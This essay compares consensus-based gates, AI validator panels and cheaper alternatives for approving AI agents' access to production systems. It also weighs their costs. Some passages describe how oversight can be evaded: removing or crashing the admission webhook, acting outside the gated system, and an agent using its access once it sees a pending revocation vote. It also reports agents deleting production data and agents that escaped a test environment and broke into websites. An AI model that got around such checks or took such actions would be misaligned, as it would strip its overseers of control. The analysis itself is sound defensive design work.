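Threshold signatures also normally hide who signed. Semantic Quorum Assurance merges the votes into one short signature that still comes with a list of signers, and leaves execution to a gate. The example ecosystem could use both methods, keeping the individual signed votes for audits and using a threshold signature for the final command. This works most easily when the target is a blockchain account. Many cloud services authenticate with a password or a temporary token, so some component still has to hold or issue one.

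*Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain* (2024) proposes threshold signatures, or a protocol such as PBFT, for the narrower task of passing a language model's answer to a program on a blockchain. Several computers put the same question to a model the user has chosen, agree on a result, and send it to the program. This protects the program from one computer that submits a made-up answer, but not from a wrong answer by the model, because every computer uses the same model.

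### Going around the gate

He and Yu argue that no change can take effect in their system without a valid contract and the required votes. Their proof assumes that every change goes through the gate and that the signing keys and the registry remain secure. OpenKedge likewise excludes tampering by administrators. Both therefore leave out the case where an engineer logs in and grants the permission by hand.

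Changes could bypass the gate in the prototype of Semantic Quorum Assurance in three ways. The prototype connects its gate to Kubernetes as an "admission webhook", which means that Kubernetes sends proposed changes to the gate and blocks any that the gate rejects. An administrator who can edit the list of webhooks can remove the gate. Operators can also configure Kubernetes to let changes through when a webhook does not respond, in which case an attacker could bypass the gate by crashing it. The gate also does not check changes made outside Kubernetes, such as changes to the cloud provider's permission settings.

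A careless setup can have the same effect. *AgentCity* requires fixed software to turn its agents' decisions into enforceable programs. If whoever sets up the system also lets an agent install programs directly, that agent can bypass the software.

A log alone cannot prevent every unapproved change. In He and Yu's OpenKedge, the log rejects any outcome that does not match an approved contract, and the system calculates its current state from the log. This works for information that exists only in the log, such as whether a shop is listed as open. But if someone deletes a server without approval, the server stays deleted even though the log omits the deletion. The log is then wrong, and only a comparison with the real system would reveal the bypass.

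In the example, the owners should remove everyone's permanent write access to production and treat any change to the gate as a structural change that needs five approvals. A separate team should receive an alert whenever a permission appears without a certificate. The deployment agent's new access must not extend to the servers that run the gate or store its log.

### Changes that nobody can undo

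Voting to withdraw an agent's access does not restore files the agent has already deleted. In an example from He and Yu, an agent has to free space on a backup disk. It finds a folder named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the only copies from which the company could restore its database. Money can be just as hard to recover. Xia and colleagues report that a misconfigured data source cost Moonwell, a lending service on a blockchain, $1.78 million.

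Semantic Quorum Assurance gives each proposal a score for how much harm it could do, from 0 to 1, and demands stronger approval as the score rises. The base score is

*R*₀ = max(*B* × *P*, *γI*, *λD*)

where *B* is the share of the system affected, *P* the level of privilege required, *I* how irreversible the change is and *D* how sensitive the data is. The operator chooses the weights *γ* and *λ*. Because the formula takes the largest term, harmless data cannot offset an irreversible deletion. Missing or old evidence, measured by *U* with its own weight *η*, then raises the score:

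*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*)

Suppose the deployment agent's request has *B* = 0.5, *P* = 0.8, *γI* = 0.7 and *λD* = 0.6. The largest term is 0.7. If *ηU* is 0.5, the final score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The hard part is choosing *I*. Granting write access is itself easy to reverse, but an agent with write access may be able to delete a database. A permission's score should therefore reflect the worst action it allows.

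It is often better to make the action reversible. The production system could move deleted files to a store the agent cannot empty and keep them there for thirty days. The owners could also grant access to one service at a time, so a mistake does less damage.

If the votes are on a blockchain, the gate must also check that the result is final. *AgentCity* is designed to run on a secondary network that settles its results on Ethereum. In one common kind of secondary network, results remain open to challenge, typically for about a week. A gate that deletes data during this period may act on a vote that the network later cancels.

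*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) divides authority over each task among three branches. Legislation sets the task and its limits, execution carries it out inside trusted hardware, and adjudication checks the result. An agent cannot release a result or take an irreversible step until adjudication has verified it, and disputed cases go to a "Judicial DAO". This prevents an agent from judging its own work, although the adjudicators may share its blind spots.

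### Human vetoes and emergency pauses

A change is easiest for a person to stop after the vote and before it takes effect. For a high-risk request, the gate could wait 24 hours after receiving the certificate, and any of several named people could cancel the request during that time. Asking people to approve every request would work less well because, as He and Yu point out, someone who reviews dozens of harmless requests an hour starts to approve them carelessly.

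In an emergency, administrators of Semantic Quorum Assurance can freeze the system, and the gate then refuses all changes. However, the freeze does not affect access already granted, so an agent with a thirty-day credential could keep writing to production for weeks. The gate should instead issue fifteen-minute credentials and renew them only while the agent's permission remains valid and no freeze is in force. A freeze would then stop the agent within fifteen minutes.

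Stopping an agent should require fewer people than giving it power. One on-call engineer could be allowed to pause the deployment agent, even though granting its access takes five validators. A mistaken pause usually causes a delay, but stopping an agent halfway through an update can leave the production system broken, so the engineer also needs a way to restore the last working version.

OpenKedge protects human decisions less firmly. One of its sample rules stops an agent from overriding a change that a person made within the past hour, but only if the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Under that rule, a highly trusted agent can override the person immediately, and any agent can do so after an hour. When proposals conflict, the system ranks them by

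priority = *α* × authority + *β* × trust

so a large enough *β* could let an agent with a good record outrank a human. If two proposals tie, the system refers the decision to a person. A real veto should stay in force until someone with the same authority lifts it.

He and Yu also cover the opposite emergency, in which people must make a change at once but the validators cannot vote. Their "break-glass" procedure lets authorised people bypass the vote, with strong identity checks, limits on how often they can do it, and a review afterwards. An attacker would look for this bypass first, so in the example it should cover only a short list of actions, such as revoking access or restoring an earlier version.

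The system should pause an agent's access before any vote to revoke it. *AgentCity* notes that anyone can see pending governance decisions on a public blockchain. An agent that sees a vote against it could use its access before the decision takes effect.

*BlockA2A* (2025) includes a component that automatically flags agents for Byzantine behavior, halts what they are doing and immediately revokes their permissions. This is faster than waiting for a person, but an attacker who can trigger false alarms can shut down honest agents. The design records actions on a blockchain and controls access with programs that run there. Its successor, *InterSAGE* (2026), replaces the blockchain with ordinary cryptography so that it can also run on small devices and on networks with no outside connection.

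### What the complete designs decide, and what supports them

The designs in the table have very different goals. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the classical vote directly to AI outputs. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a registry where agents publish their services and find others. GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators use language models.

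| Design | Who decides | What the identity covers | Fault limit | What they check | Who can intervene | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Quorum Assurance with OpenKedge | 2, 4 or 7 AI validators | Key, model family and role | No fixed *f*; weighted votes | Whether a change is safe | Administrators, by freeze or bypass | Prototype and constructed tests |
| deVadoss and Artzt | 3*f* + 1 AI modules | The module that sent a message | *f* modules | Whether enough modules agree | People, as future work | Proposal only |
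| Ruan | Adjudication branch | Agent and its hardware | Depends on the blockchain | Results and irreversible actions | Judicial DAO | Worked example on paper |
| *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* | Validators with deposits | User, code and configuration | Depends on the protocol chosen | Order of messages | Other agents can request missing messages | Simulations and an identity prototype |
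| Xu | A "Root platform" | Publisher and service | Trusts the Root platform | Control, authorisation and hashes | Root platform | Reference implementation |
| GenLayer | AI validators | Validator's account | Simple majority, then appeals | Result of a contract | Anyone, by appeal | Test network |

deVadoss and Artzt come closest to using Byzantine agreement as a complete safety method. To tolerate one faulty AI module, they run four modules and act only when at least three agree. They suggest PBFT for the strongest guarantee and a simpler vote where speed matters. In their example of a self-driving car, four of five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on.

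The example shows why a majority vote is a poor safety rule when one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. Hitting a person is far worse than braking for a bag, so one credible warning should be enough to slow the car. The same reasoning applies to validator 5's objection that the deployment agent would gain access to customer records. deVadoss and Artzt also suggest restarting or replacing modules that often disagree with the rest, which could remove the one validator that notices what the others miss. They acknowledge that modules with a shared bias can consistently agree on a bad decision, and recommend varied designs. They cite the Space Shuttle as a precedent, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software.

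He and Yu have the most relevant test results. They ran each test scenario five times, which gave 600 trials with harmful changes.

| Method | Harmful changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several validators using the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The full system approved about two of the 600. Replacing the validators' specialist roles with a generic one raised harmful approvals to 14.8%, so each validator's instructions matter a great deal. When the specialists kept their roles but lost their vetoes, the figure was 3.7%.

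Some of the improvement over a single model may come from better models instead of more varied ones, because all the validators in the single-model group used a small, fast model, while the full system could also use two of the strongest general models. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, so the results do not show how the system would perform against an attacker who writes requests to mislead it. When they simulated validators whose errors were fully correlated, harmful approvals rose to 8.4%.

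The system's smallest panels, used for low-risk changes, have only two validators, whereas PBFT needs four to tolerate one Byzantine validator. He and Yu set the weights so that one compromised validator cannot approve a change alone, but either validator may be able to block it.

The validators in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* put messages in order but do not judge what the messages propose. For each topic, a changing group of validators who have put down deposits collects short digests of the agents' messages, orders them and publishes the result. Other agents compare this with their own records and request anything they missed. The network guarantees only that related messages stay in order, so that an agent never processes an update before the original announcement, for instance. This is enough for finding a collaborator, but a gate needs one agreed order for all the changes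 that affect a permission. The simulations, with 100 and 200 agents, measured how well agents found each other, not how well the validators agreed.

In OpenAgenet, the Root platform checks that a publisher controls its identifier, that the node forwarding the submission is authorised and that the files match their hash. It then signs a proof of publication. The same checks apply when a publisher updates its service. Root acts as a trusted certifier and does not hold a Byzantine vote, and coordination between several Root platforms is unfinished. Publication does not permit a service to act on anyone's system. Xu separates what the protocol requires, what the existing software does and what one deployment has shown. The same distinction would be useful for the other designs. Ruan's detailed account of international payments, for example, describes how a system would work, not one that has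 run.

Rajesh Ranjan and colleagues' *LOKA Protocol* (2025) has a broader aim, combining agent identity and accountability with what they call ethical consensus. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes it as having layers for identity, governance, security and consensus. According to *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025), agents would start from shared ethical baselines and make decisions that suit the context. Such baselines leave open the harder question of how to apply them to a specific request. For example, seven validators can agree that access should be proportionate but disagree about whether thirty days of write access meets that standard.

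### AI validators on a running network

Few public networks let language models vote. Xia and colleagues found only isolated studies of AI in blockchain consensus and governance. Of 13 proposed Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents, two had reached final status. One of the 13, ERC-8033, describes a council of agents that answer questions by hidden vote, with deposits at stake. Developers sometimes use a standard before it is final, so these figures do not measure adoption.

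GenLayer is a working example. Its validators settle the results of "intelligent contracts", programs on a blockchain that can read web pages and interpret ordinary language. GenLayer's examples are summarising an article and interpreting a contract clause. One validator, the leader, runs the program and proposes a result. The others run it independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal later so that none can copy another's. Since two correct summaries rarely use the same words, validators can use a model to check whether different answers are equivalent.

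In GenLayer, a small group of validators votes by default, and a simple majority is enough to accept a result. Developers can require more validators at a higher price. Anyone can appeal an accepted result during a fixed period, which sends the case to a new and larger group. The result becomes irreversible when the period ends without an appeal or after the last round.

Larger groups help against scattered dishonest validators. If a third of a large pool is malicious and the network picks five at random, the malicious ones have a majority about 21% of the time. With eleven, the figure falls to about 12%. An appeal helps only if somebody notices the bad result in time.

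GenLayer justifies its method with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. GenLayer's validators may use different language models, but that does not guarantee independence. The panel of nine judges also came from several model families, and its votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. The theorem therefore gives much less assurance here than the number of validators suggests.

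GenLayer appears to be at the testing stage. Encapsulate's undated post *Why GenLayer is More Than "Just Another Smart Contract Platform"* lists the Asimov test network as live, with rewards for participants, and Bradbury as the next one. The work planned for Bradbury includes attacks on the validators and appeals with several rounds.

A developer could write a GenLayer contract to evaluate the deployment agent's request. The company would still need its own gate to turn the result into write access, which should happen only after the appeal period ends.

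## What agreement costs, and when a simpler arrangement is enough

In a vote among seven AI validators, each validator judges the proposal, and then they exchange messages to agree on one result. These two steps use most of the resources needed to run the vote. Computer scientists have spent four decades reducing the number of messages, but when the validators are language models, judging takes far more resources than messaging.

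### Counting messages

The pre-prepare, prepare and commit rounds of PBFT's normal case take, in that order,

(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1)² + *n*(*n* − 1) = 2*n*(*n* − 1)

messages, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the count.

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) presents a protocol for blockchains with hundreds of validators, in which every message goes to or from the leader. The validators report their latest state, and the leader sends out a proposal. The validators return signed votes, which the leader combines into a certificate and sends to everyone. After three rounds of voting, the leader announces the decision. With *n* validators, the whole process takes eight steps of *n* − 1 messages each.

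| Validators | PBFT, 2*n*(*n* − 1) | HotStuff, 8(*n* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 84 | 48 |
| 31 | 1,860 | 240 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 792 |

In exchange, HotStuff takes longer to reach a decision. If each wave of messages takes 100 milliseconds to cross the network, PBFT decides in 0.3 seconds and HotStuff in 0.8. With a steady stream of proposals, one HotStuff vote can count as the first vote on the newest proposal and as a later vote on the ones before it. This raises throughput but doesn't speed up any single decision. *HotStuff-1* (Kang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) saves two waves compared with an earlier successor to HotStuff by sending clients a confirmation after the first phase.

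HotStuff reduces communication more when a leader fails. A new PBFT leader may have to forward reports from *n* − *f* validators, each with a certificate of *n* − *f* signatures, to everyone else. With 100 validators and 33 faults, the leader would send 67 × 67 × 99, or about 444,000, signatures. A new HotStuff leader forwards only the latest certificate, which the validators can compress into one signature.

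### Why agreement cannot always be cheap

About forty years ago, Danny Dolev and Rüdiger Reischuk proved that the number of messages any deterministic protocol needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to *f*² + *n*.

The argument starts with *f*/2 validators that ignore the first *f*/2 messages they receive. Suppose the protocol stops sending messages to one of them after *f*/2. That validator might be correct, and the validators meant to send those messages might be Byzantine and have withheld them, so it would have to decide without receiving any messages. The protocol must therefore send each of the *f*/2 validators more than *f*/2 messages, or more than *f*²/4 in total. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit and Gilbert, 2023) extended the quadratic bound to every non-trivial form of agreement, so a group cannot avoid it by accepting a weaker guarantee.

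HotStuff's linear count doesn't contradict this because it assumes one correct leader on a working network. If 33 of 100 validators fail in turn as leader, the group may need 34 attempts and about 27,000 messages. The linear count also leaves out the work of bringing all the validators into the same view. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)*, put HotStuff's worst case at the cube of the group's size and presented a protocol whose worst case is the square. Lewis-Pye (2022), in *Quadratic worst-case message complexity for State Machine Replication*, presented a single protocol with a quadratic worst case and a linear average.

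*Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) shows that agreement takes quadratic communication because every correct participant must learn the result. If delays have a known limit and slightly fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, the group can fix the outcome with communication proportional to *n* log *n*. A permission vote might use this, because the gate needs the result at once but the validators could fetch it later.

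None of this matters much for the deployment agent's request. With two faults, *f*²/4 is a single message.

### What committees, sampling and combined signatures assume

Having a small committee decide for a larger group reduces the number of messages. If at most two of 100 validators are Byzantine, any seven can run the vote and send the result to the rest, who accept the answer reported by a majority of the seven. This is safe only while no more than two of the 100 are Byzantine.

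If the number of faults may grow with the group, the members have to draw the committee at random and accept some risk. Suppose 200 of 1,000 validators are Byzantine. A random committee of 31 tolerates ten Byzantine members but has about a 3% chance of containing more. With a committee of 100, the risk of exceeding the limit falls below 0.1% per draw. This method also requires that an attacker can neither predict the draw nor corrupt the chosen members afterwards.

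Sampling reduces the work by having each validator rely on a random selection of the others' votes. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (Gnan, Kapitza and Berger, 2026) mentions protocols that use smaller quorums by requiring them to overlap only with high probability, not with certainty. Such a quorum would be a poor way to approve permissions, because fewer validators would have to be wrong for a bad approval to pass.

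BLS, a signature scheme common on blockchains, saves space and checking time by merging many signatures into one of constant size, but a powerful quantum computer could forge BLS signatures. *Vantage* (Polyanskii, 2026) reports that the new quantum-resistant standards cannot merge signatures, so a certificate from a group of 100 grows to between 162 and 526 kilobytes. Five such signatures take up 12 to 39 kilobytes, so the example ecosystem could switch easily. Polyanskii's protocol uses no signatures, so an auditor cannot check its votes later.

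### Measured speeds

Recent systems reach agreement across continents in well under three seconds. *Mysticeti* (2023) describes the protocol that the Sui blockchain adopted. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) reviews tests of Tendermint, which many blockchains use. *BATS* is a small project that holds a PBFT vote before AI agents' commands run.

| System | Validators | Network | Time | Load |
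|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFT-SMaRt with a committee (Gnan and colleagues) | 7 voting, 9 observing | Simulated, with real delays between 16 cloud regions | 0.29 s on average | One request at a time per client |
| Vantage (Polyanskii) | 100 | Emulated, ten regions | 0.49 s median | 250,000 transactions per second |
| *Mysticeti* | 137 | Test deployment, nine regions | 0.65 s median | 5,000 per second |
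| Tendermint (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi) | 128 | 16 regions | 2.5 s per block | 438 per second |
| *BATS* | 4 | Local cluster | 6.5 ms median | 20 repetitions |

The BATS figure comes from the project's own small test on a local network. No remote language model answers in 6.5 milliseconds, so the figure presumably covers the vote but not the time a model would take to decide how to vote.

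The first row is closest to the seven-validator example because its committee has seven members and needs five votes. But the software chose members close to each other, mostly in Europe, which makes them more likely to fail at the same time.

Message counts are a poor guide to these speeds. When Tendermint grew from 16 to 128 validators, the number of vote deliveries rose about 64-fold, but blocks took only 18% longer. About one second of the 2.5 seconds was a fixed wait in the default settings. Using fewer waves does not always shorten the wait for clients. Gnan and colleagues tested a protocol that skips one wave but needs votes from 13 of 16 validators instead of 10. The leader finished sooner, but clients in several regions waited longer.

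Crashes slow agreement more. In the *Mysticeti* tests, with three of ten validators down, a HotStuff variant took over 15 seconds because it kept waiting for crashed leaders. Mysticeti, which lets several validators propose at once, stayed below one second.

### What the judgments cost

Suppose each validator reads 50,000 tokens of evidence and writes 3,000, including its reasoning. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language model companies bill for. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and an OpenAI rate table.

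| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | One judgment | Seven judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.13 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.26 | $1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.65 | $4.55 |

The 84 protocol messages, at perhaps half a kilobyte each, come to 42 kilobytes and cost far less than a cent.

Judgment also takes most of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 31.3 seconds to the first token and 54.1 tokens per second after that for Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. A 500-token verdict would therefore take about 40 seconds. Even if all seven validators work in parallel, that is about 140 times as long as the 0.29 seconds for agreement. Anthropic sells a mode of Opus 5.5 that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, but a similar speed-up here would still leave a wait of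 about 16 seconds.

A validator that investigates costs more than one that reads a file once. *Token Coherence* (2026) shows that if every agent rereads all the shared material at every step, the cost is proportional to the number of agents, the number of steps and the size of the material. If seven Opus validators each take 20 steps, reread 50,000 tokens at every step and write 10,000 tokens over the whole investigation, the vote costs about $29. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for rereading stored text, which reduces the total to about $4, before any fee for storing it. If each step took 40 seconds, the investigation would last over 13 minutes.

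Long files add further delay. Epoch AI found that for two GPT-5.6 models, the wait for the first token grew more than proportionally with the length of the prompt. Letting the models debate would also multiply the number of model calls. In one set of runs by Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, agents needed 9 to 14 rounds to agree. At that rate, seven validators would need 63 to 98 calls instead of seven.

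Spending a few dollars on a vote is reasonable for a decision about write access to production, but expensive for every email an agent sends. This is a good reason to reserve the vote for structural changes.

### Costs that do not appear on the bill

A vote also blocks some good changes. Suppose each validator wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently of the others. With all seven working, 2.6% of good changes get fewer than five approvals. If one validator is offline, the figure rises to 11%, and if two are offline or hostile, it reaches 41%. A single approver with the same error rate would block 10%, so the vote blocks fewer good changes only when all seven are working. If the validators ran the protocol themselves, they would add delays, since the model groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested failed mostly by stalling.

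Delay does the most harm when the change is a repair. If the deployment agent needs access to end an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, the outage costs over $13,000 during the 13-minute investigation, while the models cost about $4. Outages like this are the reason to keep a narrow break-glass procedure.

Seven validators also have seven keys to store, replace and revoke. Replacing each key every three months means 28 replacements a year, each of which requires an update to every gate.

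Keeping the validators different takes continuing effort, because each model has its own prompts, contract and update schedule. Seven validators need at least four model providers, so that no provider has to run more than two and a fault at any one provider stays within the limit of two faulty validators. With only three providers, at least one must run three validators, and an outage there leaves only four votes. BATS similarly runs three of its four nodes on models from different companies and the fourth on fixed rules alone.

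### Simpler arrangements

BATS's description lists accidents that it attributes to the lack of a consensus layer. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. A vote might have prevented this, but so might a rule that blocked all changes during the freeze, or a requirement that one person approve the agent's changes. Many ecosystems need an independent check of this kind more than they need Byzantine agreement.

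**One accountable approver** has the least overhead. A named engineer reviews each request and signs it, and the gate accepts only that signature. This works well when one organisation bears the consequences and can undo the change. It fails if the engineer is careless, absent or loses the key.

**Requiring several human or AI signatures** removes the dependence on one person. The agent sends its request to seven approvers, collects at least five signatures and submits them to the gate. This takes about 14 messages. Two competing requests may both get five signatures, but the gate carries out whichever arrives first and then raises the structure counter, so the second has to start again. Because the gate sets the order, the approvers don't have to agree on one and need no leader or PBFT.

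With a single gate, everyone must trust whoever controls it, because the controller can grant permissions without any vote. Running PBFT behind that gate would not remove this weakness. Byzantine agreement becomes worthwhile when several gates must agree, or when the validators share the power to act through a threshold signature.

**A crash-tolerant cluster** keeps the gate's records available when machines fail. Paxos, the classic protocol of this kind, needs one round trip and a linear number of messages under a stable leader, according to Yin and colleagues. Five machines can tolerate two crashes, whereas PBFT needs seven to tolerate two Byzantine faults. The cluster is unsafe if any machine sends false messages.

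The choice therefore depends partly on how often machines send false or conflicting messages. *Mysticeti* reports that crashes are very common on blockchains of this type, while nobody had observed equivocation on Sui's main network in the preceding year. This supports using the simpler cluster, which tolerates only crashes. But Sui's validators sign their blocks, so equivocation would leave evidence, and they might behave differently in a system where it left none.

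**A public log** exposes misconduct after it happens. Its entries form a hash chain, like the handover certificates between epochs. BATS keeps such a log and describes it as tamper-proof, but an intruder who controls the only copy can change entries and recalculate every hash. Outsiders can detect this only if they have kept copies of recent hashes. A log is enough for changes that the owners can reverse, such as granting access to a test system, but not for irreversible ones, such as deleting a database.

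**Detecting equivocation without consensus** is another option. *Addressing the state-layer gap in autonomous actor architectures*, a post by the developer Character_Bison5968 about their own system, proposes that agents share data in a form that gives the same result in whatever order updates arrive. Any agent that finds two conflicting statements signed by the same agent passes them on, and the others permanently exclude the signer. This could suit shared notes, but it does not suit permissions, because two honest agents can, without equivocating, make changes that are each acceptable but dangerous together.

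Some changes need no common order. Sui lets a transaction skip consensus if it affects only things that one party owns. More than two-thirds of the validators still certify it, which took about a quarter of a second in the *Mysticeti* tests. An owner could use such a route to reduce its own agent's permissions, since nobody else's request competes with that change.

| Arrangement | Messages per decision | What it withstands | When it fails |
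|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 2 | A misled agent, if the approver notices | The approver errs or loses the key |
| Five of seven signatures and one gate | 14 | Up to four dishonest approvers trying to pass a change alone | An intruder controls the gate |
| Crash-tolerant cluster of five | About 12 | Two crashed machines | One machine lies |
| Public log | One per outside copy | Later attempts to hide a change | Nobody can undo the harm |
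| PBFT with seven validators | 84 | Two Byzantine validators | Three are Byzantine |

### When one company controls every validator

Byzantine agreement may seem pointless if one company runs all seven validators, because the company, or an intruder with its main administrator account, can replace any validator or change the gate. The assumption that at most two validators are Byzantine then has no basis. Outsiders also learn little from five signatures if the company could have produced all five.

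The best argument for using Byzantine fault tolerance when one company owns all the validators is that the company needs protection from internal failures. A stolen key, a faulty server or a planted instruction can corrupt one validator while the others work properly. An airliner's control computers also have a single owner, and engineers use Byzantine fault tolerance there because a broken computer can send different readings to different parts of the aircraft. A company that gives agents wide powers has another reason to use it, since one of those agents may try to change the validators.

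This reply holds only if the company really divides control. It can check by listing every person, account and supplier and counting how many of the seven validators each could alter. Anyone who can alter five can approve any change, and anyone who can alter three can block every change. In many companies, one cloud administrator could probably alter all seven, and a better voting protocol would not help until the company removed that access.

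Even with divided control, most companies would do better with fixed rules, several signatures and a crash-tolerant cluster. PBFT is worth adding when the company has reason to suspect that a machine storing the decisions might report them falsely.

Bringing in outside validators makes a bigger difference. If the company keeps four of the seven votes, it needs at least one outside approval for every change. But four votes still exceed the fault limit of two, so a dishonest company could get two conflicting changes certified if the outsiders were divided. The full guarantee requires that no organisation hold more than two votes, so at least four organisations must take part.

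### The dispute over blockchain tools

An argument about blockchains also concerns whether outsiders should have to trust an AI company's own controls. In an interview for *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, said that the public must currently trust either the companies that build agents or outside evaluators such as METR, and that human approval cannot keep up with trillions of transactions. Her group proposes "proof of control", under which agents must prove that they have permission for what they do and cannot falsify their logs. It would use shared ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs.

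Wang says many people in AI dismiss anything connected with cryptocurrency, and Roberts finds this understandable after years of scams. He also acknowledges that the proposal could look self-serving, because the group includes several prominent blockchain supporters. But the group's advisers also include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and the Linux Foundation hosts the first version of its standard.

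Signatures, hash-linked logs and zero-knowledge proofs all work without a blockchain or a currency. A shared ledger adds a record that no single company can rewrite, which is useful to organisations that do not accept a common record keeper. Four or more known organisations can maintain such a ledger themselves with PBFT, so they do not need a public blockchain.

Neither kind of ledger shows whether a permission was wise. Roberts presents proof of control as a response to OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and broke into outside websites. The proof would have helped only if those websites had required it and had no flaw that let the agents bypass the check.
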